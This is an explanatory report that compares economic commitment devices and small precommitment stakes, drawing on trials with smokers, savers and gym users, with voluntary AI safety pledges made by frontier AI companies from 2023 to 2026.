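# Small precommitment stakes and voluntary AI safety pledges

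## What is a commitment device, and what is an AI safety pledge?

A commitment device is an arrangement that a person or organisation enters into so that abandoning a plan later will carry a penalty or be impossible. Economists have mostly studied these arrangements among people who want to save, exercise or give up a habit but expect to waver. Since 2023, the companies that build the most powerful AI systems have published promises that resemble commitment devices, stating what they will do if their technology becomes dangerous.

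*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a basic commitment device, a voluntary savings account into which smokers paid their own money for six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed forfeited it to charity. The balance was the stake, which is what a person loses by breaking the commitment.

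In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made a promise with much larger consequences. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop making its systems more capable, or to "delay the deployment of new models", whenever its technical progress outpaced its ability to apply the matching safety procedures. A pledge to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready is a pause promise. Anthropic put down no deposit, but if it broke the promise it would lose whatever trust its customers, its staff and the governments watching it had placed in its word.

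### Hard and soft commitments

*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the economic research, describes a commitment device as an arrangement in which a person restricts their own future choices by making some of them more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". The arrangement must mainly help the person carry out a plan they are likely to abandon, and it must have no strategic purpose towards anybody else. The person's motive therefore matters as much as the terms. For example, buying a single chocolate bar instead of a box may be a commitment device if the buyer is rationing herself, but not if she just wants one bar.

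Their main illustration is a runner who, before setting out on ten miles, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks instead. She thinks now that running is worth the effort, but she expects to change her mind once she is under way. Economists attribute much of this wavering to present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate costs and benefits. The contract works if, during the run, the effort of running seems to her to outweigh the benefit by less than $1,000. If the difference seems larger than that, she walks and loses the money.

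The contract can also go wrong in a way that Bryan and colleagues say economists rarely discuss. The runner on the road may know better than her earlier self. She has fresh information about how hard the run is, while her earlier self may have planned from a faded memory of the pain, in which case the contract holds her to a bad plan. The same doubt applies to any company that rewrites a safety promise. It may have given in to commercial pressure or learned that its original rule was a poor one, and the new wording alone will rarely show which.

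Commitments also differ in the consequences of breaking them. Breaking a hard commitment costs money or removes an option altogether, while breaking a soft one damages only self-respect or standing with others. Bryan and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree and illustrate it with two savings accounts: a hard one, on which the saver forfeits interest after missing a monthly instalment, and a soft one that is just labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". They also observe that soft commitments seem to be more common, although economists have very little satisfactory theory of why they should work.

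A voluntary AI pledge is a soft commitment, however drastic the action it promises, because the company puts down no deposit that it would lose by breaking the pledge. A company that pauses a model gives up sales and perhaps its lead over rivals, but those losses come from keeping the promise. The stake is what the company would lose by breaking it. Unless a law or contract attaches a penalty, that stake is the company's reputation. Damage to reputation is hard to estimate in advance, though it can turn into lost money if customers or employees leave.

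### Binding oneself and convincing others

The condition about strategic purpose excludes many arrangements from Bryan and colleagues' review. A woman who buys a season ticket to the opera to become more cultured may be using a commitment device in their sense, but not if her aim is to keep her husband away from a football game. The condition also excludes the "doomsday device" in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which commits Russia to answer any nuclear attack with total destruction. Russia wants other countries to believe it would do this so that they never attack. Bryan and colleagues leave such cases out for reasons of scope and say they do not think them unimportant.

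AI companies want their pledges to serve both purposes. When Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its policy, it described what it had hoped the first would achieve. It wanted "an internal forcing function", a rule that would compel the company to treat safeguards as a requirement for training and launching models. It also hoped for a "race to the top", in which its policy would lead rivals to adopt something similar, and it meant to use evidence from its own tests to persuade governments and competitors to act. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called its pause promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said it would like every developer of frontier AI to adopt one.

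A smoker who uses self-binding is restraining the same person in a weaker moment, but a company's promise may have to restrain different people, who had no part in writing it and have a launch date to meet. A written rule can still help in a company because safety staff can cite it in an argument. Anthropic said that its policy made the importance of safeguards clear to a "large and growing organization".

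Success also means something different for each purpose. A rule binds a company if the company acts differently because of it, whether or not any outsider notices. But a rival or a government has little reason to believe the company's promise unless they could see a breach and the breach would hurt the company. A confidential internal rule might therefore bind the company quite well, but it could not convince outsiders.

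### How a safety framework works

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Some documents define the term more narrowly. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 applied it to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded every model then on the market. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called its weights. A company then deploys the model by letting people use it. A deployed model might help a customer do harm, and even before deployment, a thief who copied the weights could strip out the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

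A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the company's framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy set one threshold at the point where access to a model would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what they could already learn from search engines and textbooks.

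An if-then commitment links a threshold to its safeguards. In the general form given in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying development or release if it needs time to prepare them. The paper's worked example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

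The developer first sets a threshold, in this case the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. It then commits to two safeguards for any model with that ability. It will deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and it will store the weights only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both commitments should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means halting development earlier, at the first signs that the model is near the threshold.

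Applying the pledge requires knowing whether a model has crossed its threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices some equipment and the model's help, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly test models on easier tasks, such as questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails the easy task would also fail the hard one. They can also leave a safety margin by letting a strong result on the easy task trigger the pledge.

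The reasoning is much less helpful once models start to pass the tests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and said it had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution in such cases. The smokers' programme had no comparable difficulty, because a laboratory can measure cotinine. An AI company must often judge for itself whether its promise applies, when one of the possible answers is expensive.

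If-then commitments are politically attractive because people who expect dangerous capabilities within a year or two can sign the same document as people who never expect them. For the sceptics, signing amounts to little more than a duty to run tests. Signing therefore demands little at first, and the heavier burdens come later, if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

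The first joint pledge came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including promises to test frontier models for dangers and to protect their weights. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had not explained how test results would affect a decision to release a model. As an if-then commitment, the pledge therefore left out much of what the companies would do if a test found a danger. Ee and O'Brien also thought it unclear how much force the promises would have without legislation.

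Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy two months later, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI then published its Preparedness Framework, which graded dangerous capabilities from "low" to "critical". Its early version allowed the release only of models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "Critical Capability Levels", but according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the company still chose the safeguards for each level case by case as of 2024. In May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies announced that they intended to have similar frameworks by the next summit, in France in 2025.

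Two further agreements date from 2026. In August, the leading companies agreed to voluntary US government reviews of frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the agreement. It may still influence the companies in other ways, but breaking it is unlikely to hurt their public reputation if the public has never read the terms.

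On 29 September, President Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it provides for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports.

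Trump described the accord as "morally binding". He also named a stake: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But that stake depends on an accident rather than a breach of the accord. A company could skip its external audit for years without mishap, or carry out all four steps and still release a model that does damage. The threat of ruin after a disaster gives every developer some reason to be careful, whether or not it signed. Duball found that nobody had announced a mechanism for enforcing the commitments.

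The question about all these documents is whether they change what companies do when keeping their promises is against their interests. Compliance alone is weak evidence of that, because a company can keep a promise by continuing to do what it did anyway. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised them before. Giné and colleagues dealt with this problem directly by offering their account to smokers at random and comparing them with smokers who had received no offer. No one can randomly assign safety frameworks to AI companies, so the nearest substitute is to look for cases where a promise conflicted with a company's commercial interest and see what the company did.

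## Why would a small penalty change a decision?

Most smokers who want to quit already have better reasons to do so than losing a deposit, such as the risk of lung cancer. Economists usually argue that a deposit can still help when those reasons have not been enough, because it only has to make up the difference between a smoker's desire for a cigarette and her existing reasons to quit at the moment she wavers.

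### Present bias

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that a person who chooses the best plan for spending her money over time usually won't stick to it, even if everything turns out as she expected. People give less weight to a pleasure or a pain the further away it is, so the weights shift as the dates in the plan draw nearer, even if the person's tastes and circumstances stay the same. Strotz showed that a person avoids this problem only if each further period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Someone who discounts the future this way will divide her spending between 1957 and 1958 in the same way whether she decides in 1956 or in 1957.

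Most people do not seem to be so steady. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on 1 February, but that when 1 April arrived, most people would put the work off and accept the extra hour. They base this on common experience and did not test it in an experiment.

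The standard model of this behaviour uses two numbers, written with the Greek letters beta (β) and delta (δ). Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took the formula from earlier work on how much one generation cares about the next, and applied it to a single person:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

U is the value of a whole plan as the person judges it now, and u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on are how well off she is now, one period from now, two periods from now and so on. δ represents ordinary patience. It is at most 1, and an event's weight is multiplied by it once for every period of delay. β is one extra reduction applied to everything in the future, however far off. If β is 1, the person discounts in Strotz's steady way and keeps to her plans, while a β below 1 means she has present bias.

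Laibson plotted the curve with β at 0.6 and δ at 0.99. With those values, an event worth 1 today is worth 0.594 if it is one period away and 0.588 if it is two. Nearly all the discounting happens between now and the next period. Economists who use the model therefore treat the person at each date as a separate decision-maker who cannot directly control the later ones. Strotz had put it more strongly: "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals."

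In surveys, a minority of people show this pattern. In one survey, described by Bryan and colleagues, Ashraf and colleagues asked clients of Philippine microlenders whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 250 in a month, and then 200 pesos in six months or 250 in seven. Someone with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1 values the delayed 250 pesos at 150 today, so she takes the 200. When both payments are months away, β reduces them equally, so she waits for the 250. Across questions of this kind, 28% of the clients were more patient about the distant choice than the immediate one. A similar study in India that used real money found 20%.

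These answers have other possible explanations. A person may see six months and seven months as about the same and pick the larger sum. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, consider it settled that steady discounting does not describe people accurately, but consider the choice among rival models open. The β and δ formula is popular partly because it makes the arithmetic easy, and this report uses it for the same reason.

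### The smallest stake that works

Suppose a task takes a person 10 units of effort on the day she does it and brings her a benefit of 15 units later. Her β is 0.6 and her δ is 1, so only β discounts the future. A week beforehand, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so she values the task at 0.6 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 3 and plans to do it. On the day, the effort counts in full, while the benefit still counts for only 0.6 × 15 = 9. The task seems to leave her 1 unit worse off, so she skips it.

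Now suppose she has agreed in advance to pay a penalty of 1.1 units, due the same day, if she skips the task. Doing the task still feels like a loss of 1, but skipping it now feels like a loss of 1.1, so she does it and never pays the penalty. A penalty worth about a tenth of the effort is enough to change her decision because the delayed benefit already offset nine-tenths of the effort.

If C is the cost today, B the later benefit and P a penalty due today, the rule is:

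P > C − βδB

The right-hand side is the shortfall, or how far the task is from seeming worthwhile at the moment of choice. The stake only has to exceed this shortfall, so it can be far smaller than the full cost of the task. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, derives essentially the same rule for a person saving up for a large purchase, where the smallest effective penalty equals the cost of saving today minus β times the expected benefit tomorrow.

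The rule also implies that a small stake can change the decisions of only a narrow range of people. In the example, anyone with a β above about 0.67 does the task without help, and a stake of 1.1 is too small for anyone with a β below about 0.59. A person with a β of 0.3 faces a shortfall of 5.5. Small stakes should therefore be most useful to people who would almost do the task without them, and the average effect could be modest even if the theory is exactly right.

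A penalty paid later must be larger to have the same effect, because the person discounts it along with everything else in the future. It must exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. Damage to a reputation usually comes some time after the decision that caused it, so it may have to be larger than an immediate fine to deter the same breach.

Whether a stake is large enough depends on the decision it has to change. If the whole task is ten times larger, the effort is 100 and the benefit is 150. On the day, the benefit counts for only 90, which is 10 less than the effort. The old penalty of 1.1 is now too small to change her decision, even though her β and the ratio of benefit to effort are the same. Similarly, the prospect of mild embarrassment might lead a company to run an inexpensive safety test but not to postpone its most important product.

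People may be somewhat more patient about larger amounts, which would weaken this conclusion. Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2010), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, ran experiments on choices between sums of money at different dates and found that discount rates fell as the amounts rose. If the larger task raised the person's β from 0.6 to 0.65, the shortfall would fall from 10 to 2.5, still more than the old penalty. Her β would have to reach about 0.66 for a stake of 1.1 to work again, and just above that she would need no stake.

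People do not simply choose enormous penalties, even though a penalty that works is never paid. Strotz attributed this to uncertainty about what they will want, and be able to do, in the future. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that illness will prevent a person from doing the original task, and that she will have to pay the penalty anyway. Seen in advance, the task has a net benefit of 5, so her average gain from a contract with a penalty of 1.1 is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1.1, or about 4.4. With a penalty of 100, it is −5.5, and she would do better to sign nothing. John's model also includes this risk, which leads a person who knows her own β to choose the smallest penalty that will work, or none at all.

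A penalty may also be legally unenforceable. Laibson points out that American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty meant to make someone keep an agreement rather than to compensate a party for a loss. A bank loses nothing when a customer fails to save for her own retirement. A deposit contract, in which people put up their own money and lose it if they miss a goal, reduces the need for a lawsuit because somebody else already holds the money.

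### Misjudging one's own present bias

A person choosing her own penalty must predict how she will feel later, and she may be wrong. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) added a third number to the model, β̂ ("beta-hat"), for the β a person expects to have in future. A person who predicts her present bias correctly has a β̂ equal to her β. A completely naive person has a β̂ of 1 and expects to carry out all her plans. A partially naive person knows that she has present bias but underestimates its strength, so her β̂ is between her β and 1.

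Suppose the person facing the original task has a true β of 0.6 but believes it is 0.65. She expects the benefit to count for 9.75 on the day, which leaves a shortfall of 0.25. To be safe, she doubles that and signs a contract with a penalty of 0.5. On the day, the real shortfall is 1, which is more than the penalty, so she skips the task and pays. Without the contract, she would also have skipped the task but kept her money.

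If she had overestimated her self-control even more and believed her β was 0.7, she would have expected to do the task unaided, declined the contract, and skipped the task without paying anything. If she had known her true β, she would have chosen a penalty of 1.1 and done the task. The contract hurts people who know they need help but underestimate how much. John offered savings contracts to people in the Philippines and found signs of this pattern, as participants chose low penalties and often defaulted.

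In John's model, the slightest naivety leads to failure, because each person picks exactly the penalty she thinks she needs, with no margin for error. That is probably too pessimistic. If the person in the example believed her β was 0.62, she would expect a shortfall of 0.7, and a penalty of twice that, 1.4, would be enough. Bryan and colleagues describe a rival model in which a person estimates the probability that she will still want what she wants now. She signs knowing that she may fail, and a slight misjudgement no longer causes a sudden loss.

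Experience may not correct the mistake. John notes that a person may have learned that she cannot save on her own but never seen how she behaves under a particular contract.

Partial naivety can also make important goals harder to reach than minor ones. The example so far allows one day for the task, but O'Donoghue and Rabin study people who can keep postponing a task and can choose among several versions of it. An employee might join her company's retirement plan at once if it offered a single investment. If it offered many, she may delay because she always intends to work out the best choice soon. Raising the benefits of every option can make the delay worse, since she then plans something more ambitious that takes more effort to begin. A grander promise therefore still needs a date and an adequate penalty.

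### How a stake might do more than its cash value suggests

So far the model has included only the monetary cost of a penalty. A contract with money attached can also affect decisions in other ways, and an experiment that compares people who have such a contract with people who have no contract at all will measure only the combined effect.

The simplest explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing a sum more than one would enjoy gaining it. If losses count double, a penalty just above 0.5 would be enough for the original task. The task ten times as large would still need a penalty above 5, so loss aversion reduces the penalty needed, but larger tasks still need larger penalties. To detect loss aversion, a researcher could promise one group a reward of 1 for doing the task and have another group put down a deposit of 1 that they lose by skipping it. The difference in cash between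 doing and skipping the task is the same for both groups. The comparison would have to include people who refused to put down the deposit, because those who accept may be unusually determined.

A contract also draws attention to the task by giving it a date. Some people skip tasks because they forget them, not because of present bias (β). Sending the same reminders without a financial stake would show how much of the effect comes from attention.

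Self-image and standing with others may matter more than either. In John's model, embarrassment in front of friends is a penalty, just as losing money is, and Savani, in *The Effectiveness of Commitment Devices*, describes money and reputation as leverage over one's future actions. If breaking a promise would trouble someone as much as losing 0.8 units, adding a cash stake of 0.3 is enough to change the decision. The useful comparison is between people who make a promise and people who make the same promise with money behind it. Some promises would need to be private and others public, to separate the effect of self-respect from that of reputation.

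Finally, a stake can make it clear whether a person has kept a commitment or broken it. Suppose the task comes up again tomorrow, and the person believes she will do it then only if she does it today. Tomorrow's task is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3 to her now, so skipping today gains her 1 and loses her 3. She therefore does the task even with no penalty. If the task is ten times larger, skipping gains her 10 and loses her 30, so she still does it. A fixed cash stake becomes too small as the task grows, but this effect grows with the task. Researchers could look for it by enlarging the task while holding the stake constant, or by attaching the same stake to a precise promise and a vague one.

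The belief is the weak point, because nothing stops her from deciding that tomorrow will be different. Bryan and colleagues consider a similar explanation for soft commitments but do not find it compelling, because it doesn't explain why people wouldn't dismiss their own resolutions as empty talk. A small payment may help by making a lapse harder to explain away.

These distinctions matter for AI pledges because the companies have put down no deposits. If small stakes work in experiments mainly because people don't want to lose the money, the results are weak evidence about published promises. If the stakes work through attention, reputation or a clear line, a pledge could have some of the same effect, as long as its wording makes a breach easy to recognize.

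### Commitments meant to change what others expect

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, also wrote about self-control, and Savani borrows his description of "tactics to command one's own future performance". But his best-known work on commitment concerns people who bind themselves to influence somebody else. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.

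The bet satisfies the minimum-stake rule. At any price above $16,000, the buyer would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. He makes the bet to show the seller that he would refuse a higher price and persuade him to lower the asking price. He has no present bias or bad habit to overcome. If the seller never hears of the bet, it can only hurt the buyer, who may lose a house he would otherwise have bought for $18,000. A smoker's deposit, by contrast, can work even if she tells none of her friends about it.

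Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott applied similar reasoning to governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. A government could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but once enough houses stood on the land, protecting them would be worth the expense and the government would do it. People foresee this, so they build despite the announcement. The government is neither impatient nor weak-willed, and its aims stay the same. Its best policy changes because people have built houses expecting it to protect them. A law forbidding the government to pay for defences would help only if builders believed the law would hold.

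If a rival keeps developing its AI, a company that promised to pause may gain more by breaking its promise, so a stake that was large enough when the company made the promise may be too small when the time comes to pause.

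## Do small sums change what people do?

Small financial stakes have changed behaviour in several randomized field experiments, although most people decline to risk their own money. The theory predicts that a modest penalty will mainly help people who are already close to keeping their plans. Field experiments can test part of this prediction because they show who accepts a contract, how much each person risks and what happens once the money is no longer at risk.

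Take-up is the share of people offered a commitment who accept it. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone offered one, including those who decline. Researchers usually trust this measure most because offers are assigned at random, while people choose whether to accept them.

### Smokers' deposits in the Philippines

Giné and colleagues ran their smoking experiment with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. Bank staff approached people in the street, asked whether they smoked regularly and recruited 2,000 smokers, of whom 781 were offered a deposit account. Clients needed only 50 pesos (about $1) to open an account, and a collector then visited most of them every week for further deposits. By the end of the six months, the average client had about 550 pesos ($11) at stake, roughly 20% of a month's income.

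Only 83 people, or 11%, signed up. Even so, smokers who received the offer were 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to pass a nicotine test after six months. The range reflects different assumptions about people who never took the test. After 12 months the effect was 3.4 to 5.7 points, and about 9% to 15% of the whole sample passed. The 12-month result is more convincing because that test was a surprise and no money depended on it. Clients knew the date of the six-month test up to four weeks ahead and could pass by not smoking for a few days.

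The lowest estimate is imprecise, however, with a standard error of 1.8 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 7 points. Of the 83 people who signed up, 29 passed at six months and 21 passed at 12 months. Those 21 make up 2.7% of the 781 smokers who were offered an account. Even if none of them would have quit without it, they could account for an effect of at most 2.7 points, less than the lowest estimate. Giné and colleagues raise the possibility that the offer encouraged some of the smokers who declined it. Alternatively, chance may have inflated the result.

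The deposit's effect is also hard to separate from that of the collector's visits. Take-up was 12% among smokers who were promised a weekly visit and 4% among those who would have had to go to a branch. Three years later, one client who had quit told an interviewer that the visits had helped by reminding her. Another, who had started smoking again, said fear of losing her savings had kept her off cigarettes until the programme ended. Giné and colleagues gave a separate group of smokers wallet-sized pictures of diseased lungs and other effects of smoking, and found no significant effect on quitting. That is weak evidence against reminders in general, because a year later fewer than half of those smokers remembered the cards and knew where to find them.

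### Savings that clients could not withdraw

A locked savings account carries a milder penalty than a forfeited deposit. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with the same bank to offer 710 of its current and former clients an account that paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. Clients never lost any money, but they could not withdraw it until they reached a date or balance they had chosen, except in emergencies such as a medical bill or a death in the family.

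Of the bank clients offered an account, 28% opened one, a much higher take-up than among the smokers. People may object less to locking up their money than to risking its loss, though the clients may also have trusted the bank more than people approached in the street did. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open an account, which fits the theory, but the researchers found no clear difference among men.

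After a year, clients assigned to the offer had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos more than clients the bank had left alone. This was only about $8, or 2.7% of an average household's monthly income, but it equaled 82% of what the clients had held at the start. The estimate is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and a few large savers can easily sway an average like this. Clients assigned to the offer were also 10 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all, and this result is more reliable.

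The bank also visited a third group to encourage them to save, without mentioning the new account. Clients assigned to the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have saved more than this group, so encouragement probably explains only part of the effect.

J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary by a research centre that runs experiments on poverty, estimates that about 10% of the people assigned to receive the offer saved more because of the account. Half of the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos, which was less than 1% of an average household's monthly income. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their chosen date, and all but one of the owners left their savings in, which suggests they were content with the arrangement.

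### Why success among accepters can mislead

Halpern, French and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, compared deposits with rewards. They recruited 2,538 smokers who worked for the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark or were friends or relatives of its staff. Smokers in the reward programmes could expect about $800 for staying off cigarettes for six months. Those in the deposit programmes first had to put down $150 of their own, and could expect to get it back with $650 in rewards if they stayed off cigarettes for the same period. For a household earning $60,000 a year, the median in the company's workforce, $150 is 3% of a month's income. About three-quarters of the participants had household incomes below $60,000.

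Of the smokers assigned to rewards, 90.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those assigned to deposits. Rewards helped more people overall. After six months, 15.7% of everyone assigned to rewards had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2% of those assigned to deposits and 6.0% of those who received only the usual help. Among people who accepted, 52.3% of those who put down a deposit quit, compared with 17.1% of those who took a reward, but the deposit figure leaves out the 86.3% who declined.

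Imagine offering the deposit contract to 1,000 smokers. With the usual help, about 60 of them would quit, and with the offer 102 do, which is 42 more. Only 137 people accept, and if the offer has no effect on the 863 who decline, all 42 extra quitters must be among those 137. That is an effect of about 31 points on the people who accept, and Halpern and colleagues' own estimate is 30.8. To get back to the effect on everyone, multiply by the take-up:

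30.8 points × 0.137 = 4.2 points

This is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference between 10.2% and 6.0%. The same calculation for rewards gives 10.7 × 0.900, or about 9.6 points. Rewards had about a third of the effect on each person who accepted, but more than six times as many people accepted them.

The figures also show that smokers who accepted deposits were unusually likely to quit anyway. About 72 of the 137 quit, and if the contract caused 42 of those successes, the other 30, or about 22% of the group, would have quit without it. Among the smokers who declined, less than 4% quit. Comparing AI companies that have signed a safety pledge with companies that have not would raise the same selection problem.

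Halpern and colleagues tried to correct for this. They estimated that, among people who would have accepted either programme, deposits raised the quit rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did, with a margin of error from 3.1 to 22.8. The two programmes had the same expected value, so the gap is unlikely to come from the size of the payments and is most likely due to loss aversion. But the estimate depends on an assumption about how much more likely these people were than others to quit anyway. If that difference was at the top of its plausible range, the estimated advantage of deposits falls to 6.4 points, and the true advantage could be zero.

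The 30.8-point effect is also a poor guide to what $150 can do by itself, because it comes from comparing the usual help with a package that included $650 of someone else's money.

The benefits faded after the payments stopped. In every group, only about half of the people who had quit at six months could still prove it with a saliva test at 12 months. By then, only the reward programmes had clearly better results than the usual help. For the deposit programmes to match the reward programmes at six months, about 31% of the people offered them would have had to accept, even if the additional recruits had responded as strongly as the first ones.

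### A stake that followed a reward

In *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (2012), Royer, Stehr and Sydnor came closer to isolating the effect of the stake. They enrolled 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company and paid a randomly chosen group $10 for each visit to the company gym, up to three times a week for four weeks. When the payments ended, they invited about half of that group to stake their own money on a pledge not to go more than 14 days without a visit over the next eight weeks. If they broke the pledge, the money went to charity.

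Of the 346 employees who received this invitation, 12.4% accepted. They staked $58 on average, about half of the $120 a person could have earned from the rewards, and 63% of them kept the pledge. The rest of the rewarded employees received an almost identical email that encouraged them to set the same goal but did not mention staking money, so comparing the two groups shows what offering a stake added to encouragement.

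During the pledge period, employees who had received only the rewards were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to visit the gym in a given week, and those also invited to stake money were 9 points more likely. The invitation therefore added about 6 points, even though only one in eight people accepted it.

If all of that increase came from the people who accepted, the contract made each of them about 50 percentage points more likely to visit in a given week. This is surprisingly large, because the pledge required only one visit a fortnight, which would raise weekly attendance by 50 points only for somebody who otherwise never went. Take-up was 23% among people who had belonged to the gym before the experiment and 6% among the others, so many of those who accepted could have met the requirement with a smaller increase. Royer and colleagues consider the estimate broadly sensible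 and suggest that the contract may have encouraged people to do more than it required. Chance may also have made the effect look larger than it was.

Over the rest of the year, after the stake had ended, employees who had received the invitation used the gym about 25% more than the control group, while those who had received only rewards showed no detectable difference. The published version, *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise* (2015), reports that the difference was still visible several years later. Two months of regular visits may have been enough to form a habit. Royer and colleagues also suggest that some people made their own arrangements after learning about commitment contracts.

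### Penalties at work and payments for staying sober

The smokers and gym members decided once whether to sign a contract. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) gave data-entry workers in India a similar choice repeatedly over about a year. The workers earned a fixed sum per item entered and could set themselves a daily target. Those who missed their target earned half the usual rate for that day's work, and those who met it earned nothing extra.

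Such a contract can only reduce a worker's pay, so somebody who always worked as hard as she intended would have no reason to choose it. Yet workers set themselves a target about a third of the time, and having the option raised output by about 2% on average. Half a day's pay is a large stake on one day's work, though a tiny share of annual income. Workers could also limit their risk by choosing a low target.

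In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) followed 229 low-income male cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, for three weeks. Some received about $1 a day more, roughly a fifth of their daily earnings, if a breath test showed that they were sober when they visited the study office. The payments reduced daytime drinking, which the test measured, and raised savings by about 60%. They had much less effect on how much the men drank overall, because many drank later in the day instead.

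Schilbach also let some of the drivers choose between payments that depended on sobriety and unconditional payments. About a third chose the sobriety payments even when the unconditional ones were larger, in effect giving up money for a reason to stay sober. Only 11% to 14% accepted deposit contracts in the two smoking trials, perhaps because giving up a possible payment is easier than handing over money one already has.

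### Later trials and reviews

The largest pool of later evidence concerns rewards for quitting smoking. A systematic review by Cochrane combined 33 trials with about 21,600 participants, and *Vaping cessation interventions* reports that the reviewers had high certainty that incentives help people quit in the long term. *PERSonalised Incentives for Supporting Tobacco cessation (PERSIST) among healthcare employees* reports that those offered incentives were 1.49 times as likely to have quit after six months or more (margin of error 1.28 to 1.73). If 6% of smokers would quit without an incentive, about 9% would quit with one.

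The early deposit trials found effects of similar size among everyone offered a contract. In Halpern and colleagues' trial, smokers assigned to deposits were 1.7 times as likely to quit as those who received the usual help, and in the Philippines the offer raised the chance of passing the 12-month test by about a third. The Cochrane result makes these figures more believable, but it cannot confirm the much larger effects on people who accept deposits, because it mostly measures what happens when somebody else supplies the money.

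*Vaping cessation interventions* describes a less encouraging trial from 2024, in which Kendzor and colleagues gave 320 smokers of low socioeconomic status counselling and medication, and also offered some of them payments for staying off cigarettes. The payments made no significant difference after 26 weeks. Money may add little for people already receiving effective treatment, though a trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit.

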